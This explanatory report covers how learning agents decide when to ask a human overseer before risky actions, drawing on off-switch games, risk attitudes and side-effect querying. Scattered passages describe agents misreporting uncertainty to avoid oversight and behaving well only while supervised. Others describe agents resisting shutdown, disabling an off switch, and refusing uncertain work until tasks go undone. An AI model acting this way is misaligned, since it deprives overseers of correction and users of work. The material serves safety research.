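# Learning agents that ask humans whether uncertain risky actions are acceptable

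## Why should a learning agent ask before taking a risk?

A learning agent is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that chooses actions and improves its choices from experience. Some artificial intelligence researchers propose that such an agent should stop and ask a person a question, called a query, whenever it cannot rule out that its next action will do harm. Researchers call this person a mentor, advisor, teacher, user or oracle, and this report uses "overseer" for all of them. Most learning algorithms do not ask first, and instead find out which actions are harmful by taking them.

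### States, actions, rewards and two sorts of uncertainty

When a household robot makes coffee, its *state* at any moment is a description of whatever matters for its next move, such as where its arm is, whether the mug is full, and what else is on the counter. Its *actions* are the moves it can make, such as grasping, pouring or waiting. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. After each action, the state changes, partly by chance, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores how things are going (for example, 1 for a delivered cup and 0 otherwise).

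A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A learning robot starts without knowing some or all of these probabilities and rewards, and still has to find a good policy. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent collected and the reward a reference policy, often the overseer's own, would have collected.

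The robot can be uncertain because it lacks information (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because the outcome depends on chance (*aleatoric* uncertainty). If it doesn't know whether a mug is paper or china, a closer look settles that. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the coin flip as the standard case of chance, since no amount of study beforehand reveals how the coin will land. A question can supply missing information, but when the outcome depends on chance, somebody still has to decide whether to run the risk. Plaut thinks the agent should leave that decision to a supervisor, who may well choose to take the risk.

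### Why trial and error fails when harm is irreparable

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to favor those that lead to more reward. Many algorithms also take occasional random actions to look for better options. In their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández note that random actions can repeatedly crash a helicopter that is learning to hover. They argue that an agent that learns only from its own experience has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state as harmful, so in a dangerous environment some knowledge has to come from another source.

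Asking first matters mainly because some mistakes cause irreparable harm, which is damage that no later good performance can make up for. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because some errors can be adequately repaired even though they can't be undone. A smashed supermarket mug, for example, can be replaced for very little money.

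Plaut and his colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent starts with two untried actions. One leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other to a place that gives 0 forever, and the agent can never leave either place. Before acting, it cannot tell which action leads where.

Suppose the agent picks Action 1 with probability *p*. If Action 1 leads to Heaven, the agent's average loss over *T* steps, compared with an agent that chose correctly, is (1 − *p*)*T*. If Action 1 leads to Hell, the average loss is *pT*. The two losses add up to *T*, so in at least one of the two possible worlds the agent loses at least *T*/2, whatever the value of *p*. This loss grows in proportion to *T*, so running the agent for longer doesn't help. The agent can learn where the actions lead only by making the potentially fatal choice. If an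 overseer knows which action leads to Heaven, the agent can ask once and reduce its loss to zero.

Plaut and colleagues group the alternatives to asking by what they assume. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, either because someone periodically resets it or because it can reach every state from every other. A less obvious version of this assumption measures regret only from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad does perfectly, which seems to remove the problem by definition. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact list of catastrophic actions or a fully safe policy. A coffee robot in a stranger's kitchen can't rely on being reset, and nobody can write the list for every kitchen in advance, but the robot can ask for the missing knowledge when it needs it.

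Asking gives the agent only the knowledge its overseer has, though. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy studies an agent that can hand any choice to an advisor. Kosoy points out that no method can guarantee the best result if the same action leads to a trap in some possible worlds and is necessary for success in others, and the worlds look alike until someone takes it. Kosoy's guarantee therefore assumes an advisor who in some sense knows the true environment, an assumption Kosoy calls unrealistic. An overseer who lacks that knowledge poses a separate problem.

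Software agents face the same difficulty. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an error that would be a correctable misstatement in a chatbot can become an unrecoverable change once the system has access to tools. An early irreversible step also limits which corrections are possible later. Agents typically proceed silently, without logging the assumptions they made to fill gaps or giving a person a chance to step in. Asking provides both that chance and a record of the assumption, which is a reason to ask that does not depend on Heaven or Hell.

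### The coffee robot and the vase

The agent in Heaven or Hell does not know where its actions lead. An agent can also predict an outcome perfectly and still not know whether anyone minds. Plaut's example is a coffee robot that practised on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, then moved to a home with a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three.

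Suppose one reward rule gives an agent 1 for each cup of coffee it makes, and another does the same but subtracts 100 if the agent breaks a vase. If there are no vases in training, the two rules give identical rewards, so neither a better algorithm nor more training on the same clear counter would distinguish them. Adding vases to the training data would teach the agent about vases, but not about other things it might damage, such as a hearing aid beside the kettle in the next kitchen. Plaut adds that the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet situations that were not possible when it was trained.

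The example is most convincing for an agent with narrow experience. Unlike the coffee robot, a system that has learned from a great deal of human writing has evidence that people generally dislike having their vases broken. For such a system, the ambiguity is probably about particular cases, such as whether this folder is still disposable or whether the owner put this vase out for the rubbish collection.

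### The cycle: predict, check, ask, act, store

An agent that asks before risky actions works in a loop. For the robot that wants to reach across the counter for a mug, it goes like this:

1. Predict what could follow from the action that the policy proposes.
2. Try to rule out harm. If no plausible outcome contains any, go ahead without a question.
3. If harm remains possible, ask the overseer, and do nothing dangerous in the meantime.
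4. Act on the answer.
5. Store the answer together with the situation, so that the same question need not come up again.

A code listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows one way to build most of such an agent. The policy proposes an action, a learned model of the world simulates ten steps ahead, and a separate verifier scores the risk. If the verifier finds a definite violation, the program substitutes a safe action without asking anyone. If the risk is uncertain, it requests human approval. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action. The program logs both the proposed action and the one it executed, but nothing in the listing changes the policy or the verifier afterwards. Unless some other process learns from the log, the agent would ask again the next time it faced the same uncertain risk.

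The better model for the storing step is Confident Execution, an older algorithm from Chernova and Veloso's *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014). The agent starts with no examples and an infinite confidence threshold, so at first it asks about everything. Before each new action, it checks whether the current state is familiar and how confident its classifier is about which action to take. A state counts as unfamiliar if its distance from the most similar state the teacher has demonstrated exceeds a threshold (in their trials, three times the average distance between neighbouring examples). Confidence drops in ambiguous states, where the teacher acted differently in similar-looking situations.

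If either check fails, the agent pauses and requests a demonstration. While it waits, it keeps sensing its surroundings and resumes by itself if the situation changes into one it recognises. Once the teacher responds, the agent adds the state and the action to its examples, retrains, recalculates both thresholds and performs the action. The distance check is useful because a classifier can be most confident where it has no examples, such as in the hole of a doughnut-shaped cloud of examples.

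Confident Execution does not represent harm. It tests only whether the agent can predict the teacher's choice, so the agent might ask about a new tablecloth but would not ask about a danger that looks familiar. Chernova and Veloso also assume that the agent can pause, which a robot halfway through pouring boiling water cannot safely do. Plaut handles such delays with a fallback policy, a behaviour that keeps things safe until help arrives.

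The two halves of the cycle, checking for harm and asking when unsure, were first studied separately. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, took up Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not injure people, and imagined a software robot that frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They gave a planning program two kinds of constraint. "Dont-disturb" conditions override even direct orders, while "restore" conditions require the agent to tidy up afterwards unless the goal itself forbids it. Before adding an action to its plan, the program compares the action's effects with every dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a conflict, it must either resolve it, for example by copying the file to tape before deleting it, or refuse the action. The program never needs to ask anything, because Weld and Etzioni assumed complete and correct information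 about the initial state and fully predictable actions. They left weakening that assumption as an open problem. In 1959, John McCarthy had proposed a program that learns from outside advice. The "Ask for help" agent in Clouse's (1996) doctoral dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, sought advice when its value estimates for all the available actions were nearly equal. García and Fernández point out that nearly equal estimates are a poor sign of doubt. In a maze, for example, the true values are nearly equal because a wrong turn makes little difference.

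### Three kinds of query

In the formal work of Plaut and colleagues, the agent's query means "What would you do here?" At each step the agent observes the state and decides whether to query. If it does, it sees the action that the overseer would take, and then it chooses its own. The agent can execute the answer at once, and the overseer need not explain anything. However, the answer gives the agent little information. If the overseer moves the vase to a shelf, the robot learns one good action for this state, but not whether reaching round the vase would have been fine, or whether the vase was precious or merely in the way.

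The wording of the agent's question matters a good deal, and "Is this action safe?" is a question of fact. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to delete temporary files and then send a completion note. The agent's memory lists the folder as disposable and the recipient's address as approved, but the evidence leaves three possibilities open. Both records may still be correct. The folder may now be used for shared results, which deletion would destroy. Or the address may be out of date or planted by an attacker, in which case sending the note is the unsafe act.

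An agent about to delete a folder or send a note can distinguish safe actions from harmful ones by asking whether the path still points to temporary files, or where the address came from. Asking only "are you sure?" may not help, since a user who says yes may be thinking of the folder as it was last week. Depending on the answers, the agent can send the note, move the files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them, or escalate the matter.

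An agent does not have to ask a person about a question of fact. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a second AI model judges each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. When the second model blocks an action, it gives a short reason, and the agent proposes a different action.

Once the facts are in, someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose the robot estimates a one in fifty chance of toppling the vase if it reaches past it, and the safe route to another mug takes five minutes. Someone entitled to decide has to weigh the small chance of loss against the delay, because more facts about the vase won't settle the question. The acceptable risk need not be zero, but the overseer has to know what the risk is to judge it. The approval request in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes the state, the proposed action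 and the risk estimate, which is about the least that such a question should contain.

Confusing the last two queries causes two problems. An overseer who must certify that an action is safe can hardly ever approve it, because almost nothing is certain, so the robot never makes coffee. And if the overseer says "it's safe" but means "I'd take the chance", the agent is given false information to store as fact.

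### Asking compared with the alternatives

Plaut claims only that none of the rival approaches solves the problem, not that they are bad. Broader training probably helps, but the vase argument applies to whatever the trainers left out.

Constant supervision, in which a person checks every action before the agent takes it, would catch the problem with the vase. It becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and even with one person per agent, people may react too slowly. García and Fernández describe a family of systems in which the teacher watches and intervenes whenever they choose, and they note that monitoring is a burden and that the teacher has no rule for when to step in. Using a second AI system as the supervisor takes less human effort, but Plaut objects that it may misjudge unfamiliar situations just as the first one does. This objection applies to guard models like the one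 in *OSGuard*.

Refusing every uncertain action is appealing where actions are hard to reverse, and *Designing for Doubt* argues for abstaining when in doubt. A robot that never works near a vase will not break one. But an agent that always refuses leaves tasks undone, such as making coffee, and learns nothing because it does not see what would have happened if it had acted. Kosoy calls this extreme "Bayesian paranoia" and contrasts it with the danger of falling into traps. Asking an advisor is a way to avoid both.

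Plaut argues from these failures that agents should request supervision. Training data cannot determine what the agent should do about the vase, so some supervision is necessary. If the agent asks only when it recognises that it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, one person can perhaps supervise many agents, and under certain assumptions the rate of questions provably falls towards zero.

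The drawback is that the agent, rather than the person, has to notice trouble. An agent that does not recognize the vase as unusual will not ask about it, whereas a person watching the counter would have a chance to shout. Plaut concedes that even help given only on request may become unworkable if there are too many agents per person. He thinks nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but admits that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway.

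He also accepts that an agent whose aims conflict with its designers' would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He replies that the method is meant for training, not for catching bad behaviour after deployment. The designer leaves the agent uncertain about its own objective so that it benefits from asking. That reply seems fair, but it narrows the proposal, because supervision on request then protects people only from agents whose reports of uncertainty they already have some reason to trust.

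## When is a risk worth a question?

Almost every action carries some chance of harm, so an agent that asked about every risk would ask about nearly everything. To ask less often, it needs some idea of which risks people accept and a way to weigh how useful an answer would be against the trouble of getting it.

### Safe and acceptable are different things

An action can be acceptable even if it carries some risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses driving as an example. Everyone who drives puts other people at some risk of injury, and society treats that as reasonable. Driving 30 miles an hour over the limit is reckless, while 15 over is a harder case. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be, how much effort it would take to reduce the risk, and whether anyone could repair or compensate for the damage afterwards.

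Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefit of the action as well as the probability and severity of harm. The coffee robot's owner might reasonably refuse a one in fifty chance of a toppled vase if the only benefit is getting her coffee five minutes sooner. If the robot is fetching an asthma inhaler, the same risk is obviously worth taking. And if the vase belongs to a flatmate, the robot's owner may be the wrong person to ask.

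Clatterbuck and her co-authors quote the philosopher Hansson's condition that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian can accept the danger from traffic partly because traffic also brings her ambulances and deliveries. The flatmate benefits from the robot's shortcut only if she drinks the coffee.

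### Whose attitude to risk should the agent have?

Two people can agree on every probability and value and still disagree about whether to take a risk. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre old one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting into the new place and are certain of a table at the old one. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate goes to the old one. An AI assistant couldn't determine from their tastes and the odds alone which restaurant to choose for each of them.

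The standard way to score a gamble is its *expected utility*: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. By that measure the following bets are all worth 4.5:

- a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1
- a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001
- a draw from a million balls, of which one wins about 5.5 million and the rest lose 1

Most people would not be indifferent between two options with the same expected value if one were riskier. When the economists Holt and Laury offered people choices between lotteries, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, and 13% to 29% were risk neutral.

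Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that an agent acting for someone needs a suitable attitude to risk as well as the right goals. How closely that attitude should match the user's depends on the agent's job. A *proxy agent*, such as an assistant that sends emails in the user's name, should take risks as the user would. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, which is more like an investment fund, the developers set the attitude or offer a menu from cautious to bold, and publish track records so that people can choose.

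Part of the disagreement is about whether people mind risk itself or only bad results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's pension and wins, leaving her slightly richer. She has lost something only if she minds the risk itself. In that case, an agent in the adviser's position has a reason to ask her first, however confident it is of winning.

When nobody knows a person's attitude to risk, the philosopher Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious reasonable one. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs her passengers' permission to take them anyway, but she doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to ride without belts. An agent that applied this rule to its queries would ask before taking a risk but not before taking a precaution.

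Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the losses people suffer but not the gains they miss. A financial planner who is more cautious than her client deprives him of a chance at something he values, and he has grounds to complain. The objection seems right to the extent that precautions make people give up a lot. An agent may not need to ask before taking a precaution that makes someone ten minutes late, but it should probably also ask before keeping someone's savings in cash for thirty years.

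Matching an agent's risk attitude to its user's stops working when other people bear the risk. A self-driving car whose passenger is cautious about being late might speed by 30 miles an hour, because that gives the best chance of arriving on time, but it would endanger everyone else on the road. At the extreme, an agent that distributes electricity makes choices for millions of people. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers limit the risk attitudes an agent can adopt, whatever its user wants. Asking the passenger isn't a substitute, because she can accept a risk to herself but not to the cyclist ahead. For that, the agent needs an overseer with authority to decide for the people exposed, or a rule that such an authority has already set.

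### What an answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot gains by leaving a decision to a human. The robot is considering an action with utility *U* to the human. She knows *U*, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can do one of these things:

- act at once, which gives the human *U*
- switch itself off, which gives her 0
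- tell her what it would like to do and wait, after which she either lets it proceed or switches it off

The last option is effectively a query. Suppose the overseer is reliable and permits the action exactly when *U* is positive. She then gets *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so asking is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. A robot that decides alone must choose before it learns *U*, so the best it can get on average is max(E[*U*], 0). Asking is never worse on average, because a choice made knowing whether *U* is positive is at least as good as one made without knowing.

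Questions are free in the original game. If a question costs *c* in the overseer's time and patience, the agent should ask when

E[max(*U*, 0)] − *c* > max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking is worth 9 − 5 = 4. A reliable overseer permits the action only when it would gain 10, so asking is worth 9 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for asking. The agent should therefore ask if *c* is less than 5, which is the expected loss that asking avoids (0.1 × 50).

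Changing the size of the possible loss has an effect that is easy to overlook:

| Possible loss (probability 0.1) | Value of acting unasked | Best choice alone | Value of asking, before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | act, 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | act, 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 90 | 0 | either, 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 200 | −11 | refuse, 0 | 9 | 9 |

The question becomes more valuable as the possible loss rises to 90, and then its value stays at 9. Above 90, an agent that couldn't ask would refuse to act, so asking prevents no harm and can only recover the expected gain of 9. If the burden of asking the overseer is 12, the agent facing a loss of 200 should refuse without asking.

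The user's attitude to risk changes these figures. If she minds losses twice as much as equal gains, the loss of 50 counts as 100. Acting without asking is then worth −1, so an agent that couldn't ask would refuse, and the question is worth 9 instead of 5. The agent therefore can't work out its threshold without knowing how she weighs losses against gains.

A mistaken probability does as much damage. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 2% when it is really 10% values the question at 1 instead of 5, so if the penalty for asking is 3, it skips a question it should have asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their model of a designer building a robot for customers with varying preferences, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty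 reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Some other designs deliberately use pessimistic estimates of harm, despite losing some usefulness this way.

### What the overseer can settle and what she can't

The answer in the example is worth 5 only if the overseer can tell the good case from the bad one. If the 10% is the chance that the vase is precious, the owner knows whether it is, and the calculation holds. If it is the chance that the robot's gripper slips, she knows no more than the robot does. An owner who cares only about averages will then say yes, because the gamble is worth 4 on average, and the robot will have gained nothing by asking. A cautious owner may say no, in which case the robot learns something about her but still doesn't know whether its gripper would slip.

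When the uncertainty is a matter of luck, it is useful to ask about the overseer's attitude to risk, and one answer can cover many later decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that when an action turns out badly, the agent should tell the user how likely that outcome was and ask whether she still wants it to take such chances. They expect this to reveal more about her attitude to risk than asking her to rate the outcome, since a low rating could reflect either a bad decision or bad luck.

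An agent that makes the same modest bet all day has less reason for caution than a person who makes it once. Many people would decline a single coin flip that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, but more would accept a hundred of them, because the average gain tends toward $125 a flip. (Clatterbuck and colleagues give the figure as $250, apparently by mistake.) This reasoning holds only if the player can absorb the losses and keep playing, so it doesn't reduce the need for caution about irreparable harm.

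### Will the overseer treat the question as a warning?

Sometimes the agent knows about a danger that its overseer can't see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The floor operator can't read the sensors, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The payoff is 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve the grab if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot can predict her approval, so it grabs the item without asking, and the stack collapses.

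The outcome changes if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then knows from the question alone to stop the grab. The robot isn't sure of her priorities and gives even odds that she would want it stopped, so the expected harm avoided is 0.5 × 840 = 420, well above the cost of 100. A 12% chance would have been enough (100/840). Averaged over sound and hazardous racks, this arrangement is worth 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96 more than never asking.

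Needless questions take time and make the robot's other questions less informative. If the robot also asked about sound racks, the operator could no longer infer anything from being asked, and she would go back to relying on her 30% figure.

Tong's operator has an unusually hard task. Before she sees whether the robot asks, she must decide whether she is willing to step in, and the robot cannot tell her that the bracket is broken. A better-designed robot would include the sensor reading in its question. But many approval requests offer little more than yes and no buttons, and a person who has decided in advance to press yes is in much the same position as the operator.

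In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent learns when to ask and an overseer learns when to intervene. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the overseer either trusts it or stands ready to intervene. The rewards penalise both safety violations and interaction between the two. In a small grid world, Overman and Bayati added lava to the agent's route after it had been trained. The overseer had no information about the goal and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. Even so, the agent learned to ask near the lava, the overseer learned to intervene there, and the agent finished its task without a violation. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, as agent and overseer, on tool-use tasks with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock, and they report fewer safety violations there too.

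These agents ask because asking earns them more reward, and they don't need to be uncertain about what the human wants. This is convenient for known dangers but doesn't help with unanticipated ones, like the vase, because the designer has to define a violation before penalising it. The agent presumably also has to commit violations, at least in simulation, to learn where to ask.

### Why would the agent want to ask?

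The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to ask because it is trying to get the human what she wants and isn't sure what that is. If it is certain of *U* and she answers reliably, her answer won't change what it does, so any downside to asking makes it better not to ask. If it is certain of *U* but suspects she might answer wrongly, it does better by bypassing her.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question worth asking. An agent in a Markov decision process that can never learn more about its rewards behaves as if the average reward were the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch that a person presses with one that lightning triggers. Waiting for lightning gives the robot a random mixture of acting and stopping, which is never better than picking the better of the two. The robot gains from waiting only if the human's decision depends on *U*, the action's value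 to her. They add that even a robot with perfect knowledge of the human's wishes may need her, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't.

They and others have pointed out limits to their result. In the game, the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide. An agent with access to the owner's email could look up the vase instead of asking, which does little harm when only a vase is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences. In *The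 Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the players have private information, even an agent assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes doesn't defer.

An agent whose aims differ from the overseer's is a harder case. Suppose it gets 10 for finishing the task, whether or not anything breaks. In the running example, acting is then worth 10 to the agent and asking is worth 9, because the overseer will stop it one time in ten. The agent loses by asking even if there is no penalty for asking, and it would gain by claiming to be sure.

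This arithmetic underlies the objection that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty. Plaut's reply that asking is part of training is consistent with it, since the agent has an incentive to ask only once it cares about *U*. He allows for training that continues after deployment. But his reply doesn't cover how a designer would know that the training had worked. Plaut describes agents that might behave well only under supervision, and such an agent could ask the right questions for as long as someone was checking.

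A designer also cannot assume that an agent will be indifferent to human control by default. Three theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

### Actions the agent can undo

Estimating probabilities and utilities for every action would be difficult for a household robot. A simpler rule is that the agent may do anything it can undo and must ask about the rest. Gavšin (2011), in *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, built a stricter version on the principle "Don't Do Things You Can't Undo". The designer supplies safety rules for foreseeable situations. When none of them applies, the robot allows only reversible actions and suppresses the others without asking anyone.

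Gavšin tried two ways to measure reversibility. One compares the distances between states the robot has recorded, and robots using it in simulation came to avoid obstacles. The other simulates an action internally and estimates how hard it would be to get back to the starting state. In simulated and real trials with a movable obstacle, the robot using this second method could push the obstacle when the push was reversible, so it covered more of the floor.

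The rule fits the earlier calculation because the ability to undo an action limits the loss. If the agent can fully repair the bad case for 3, the loss falls from 50 to 3, and the question is worth only 0.3, which is less than the burden of asking almost any question.

The saving depends on a complete repair, and a robot may measure the wrong things when it checks for one. It could unplug a freezer to use the socket, plug it back in an hour later, and record that everything is back to its starting state, even though the food has begun to thaw. An agent that shares a salary list by mistake can withdraw the file but can't make people forget what they read.

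The rule would also prompt too many questions. Brewing coffee is irreversible, so a coffee robot that followed the rule strictly would have to ask before every cup. Gavšin's design avoids this because the designer's own rules cover ordinary work. A rule that covered only irreparable harm would also spare the owner questions about cheap mugs. But the agent would still need to know what she values to tell whether a replacement would satisfy her. Reversibility is probably most useful as a first filter for small actions whose effects the agent can track, and as a guide to what the agent may do while it waits for an answer.

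### When every option does harm, waiting included

The rules so far assume that the agent can stop without causing harm. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulate an autonomous ship that can't. The ship is under urgent orders to return to port. Twenty nautical miles out, it discovers that a sailor has gone overboard 5 to 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to backtrack about 10 miles and still get home, but the search and rescue would use some of that fuel. If it carries on, it abandons the sailor, and if it searches too long, it may never reach port. Waiting for instructions leaves less time to rescue the sailor.

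Jones and colleagues distinguish conflicts like this one from conflicts in which the rules themselves contradict each other. Designers can find many contradictory rules before deployment, but they can't foresee every situation in which compatible rules require the same fuel or the same half hour, or in which the agent doesn't know enough to tell whether it can obey them all.

Across 1,000 simulated voyages, a policy that weighed the value of rescuing the sailor against the value of returning home made a sensible trade-off on average. In some runs, however, the ship sighted the sailor and then turned for home, which violates a widely held norm that rescuers must help a person once they have seen them. A policy that could abandon the search only before sighting the sailor performed nearly as well on both measures. A risk to the ship that was too high during the search became acceptable after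 the sighting, although the ship had no more fuel than before.

In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the autonomous ship can protect only one. An unopposed attack lasts up to 30 minutes, with a chance of boarding every minute, and succeeds 95% of the time. The autonomous ship did better by going where the expected saving in ransom was greatest than by going to the nearest attack or the richest target. Any plan leaves three ships undefended, so asking the overseer whether a plan is acceptable would be pointless. The overseer needs to hear the alternatives and choose between them.

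The ask-or-act rule still works when every option is harmful, as long as the agent compares whole courses of action with each other rather than comparing one action with a harmless alternative worth 0. Suppose the agent has two courses open and is 60% sure which is right. The overseer would value the right one at −10 and the wrong one at −60. If the agent chooses without asking, it gets 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−60) = −30 on average. If it asks, it gets −10, minus any harm done while it waits. The answer is therefore worth 20, and the agent should ask unless the delay would do more than 20 worth of damage, as it easily might if pirates were a few minutes from boarding.

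Jones and colleagues want the agent to resolve such conflicts itself. In their example, a ship has orders to deal with both an imminent pirate attack and an unidentified object drifting through the shipping lane. It sends an aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon and heads for the pirates. An agent could look for an option like this before asking a human. It can also ask some questions much earlier. For example, the ship can ask its overseer before leaving port whether it may ever leave behind a sailor it has sighted, since the answer doesn't depend on how much fuel it has.

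## Which side effects should the agent ask about?

An agent can ask its questions before it starts work if it first identifies what its possible plans would change. Most plans change many things, including the agent's position and battery charge, and people don't want to answer a question about each one. Two papers show how an agent can find the few changes worth asking about. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) covers an agent that already has an acceptable plan and is looking for a better one. Its sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), covers an agent that has no acceptable plan yet.

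### Free, locked and unknown features

In both papers' example, an overseer tells a robot to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The robot could instead go through an open door, push one of two boxes out of the way and open a second door. The overseer knows whether the boxes hold anything fragile, but the robot doesn't. In the 2018 version, the robot can also walk around all the boxes, which takes longest and still requires opening the second door.

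The robot describes its surroundings with *features*, such as its location, the cleanliness of the carpet, and the position of each box. It sorts them into three lists:

- *free* features, which it knows it may change, such as its own location and the switch
- *locked* features, which it knows it must not change, such as the position of a priceless vase
- *unknown* features, which here are the carpet, the boxes and the doors

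The overseer has only two lists, free and locked, because she considers every feature to be one or the other. Any feature that the robot lists as free or locked is on the same list for her, but the robot's two lists may not include every feature.

Until the overseer gives permission, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. The design's safety comes from this rule, not from the quality of the robot's questions. A bad question wastes the overseer's time, but the robot still changes only what it has permission to change. Under this rule, the coffee robot would leave the vase alone if its model of the kitchen included a vase.

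The agent asks about a feature, for example "May I get the carpet dirty?" A yes permits the agent to dirty the carpet in any plan. An agent that collects safety labels for single actions usually learns less from each answer, but it can work with a cruder model of the world.

### The best plan within the permissions

The robot finds its best permitted plan by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. The program chooses *x*(*s*, *a*), the *occupancy measure*, which is the expected number of times the robot will take action *a* in state *s*. Visits *t* steps in the future count for only γ^*t*, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The program maximises total reward,

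Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*),

subject to these constraints:

- **Flow.** For every state *s*′, Σ *x*(*s*′, *a*′) = γ Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + 1[*s*′ = *s*₀]. Here *T* gives the probability of moving to *s*′, and the last term is 1 for the starting state and 0 otherwise. The robot can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. Without this constraint, the program could collect the reward for the switch without crossing the building.
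- **Permissions.** *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every state *s* in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. If the carpet is unknown, the robot can never be in a state where the carpet is dirty.
- **Goal.** The total of *x*(*s*, *a*) over the goal states must be at least δ. The 2020 paper adds this constraint because a robot that stays put changes nothing and would otherwise count as safe.

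In state *s*, the policy takes action *a* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the total for *s*. The goal constraint also acts as a deadline. The 2020 experiments used γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, so a single visit to the goal satisfies the constraint only if it comes within 21 moves.

The permissions constraint rules out even a small chance of an unapproved side effect. If the robot has a one in a thousand chance of slipping onto the carpet as it passes, the constraint forbids the whole route until the overseer frees the carpet. When outcomes are random, Zhang and colleagues suggest capping the occupancy of the unsafe states instead. Someone then has to choose the cap, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

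### Features that could matter, and features that can't

A *dominating policy* is the best safe plan under some combination of locked and free features. The *relevant features* are the unknown features that at least one dominating policy changes. To find them, the robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free, notes what that plan changes, and then locks those features in various combinations and plans again. For the switch, it goes like this:

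| Features locked | Best remaining route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| none | across the carpet | carpet |
| carpet | past box 1 | box 1, door 2 |
| carpet, box 1 | past box 2 | box 2, door 2 |
| carpet, box 1, box 2 | around the boxes | door 2 |
| carpet, door 2 | none | none |

Four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot solves the program for only 5 of them. For instance, the best route with the carpet locked doesn't touch box 2, so locking box 2 as well would give the same route.

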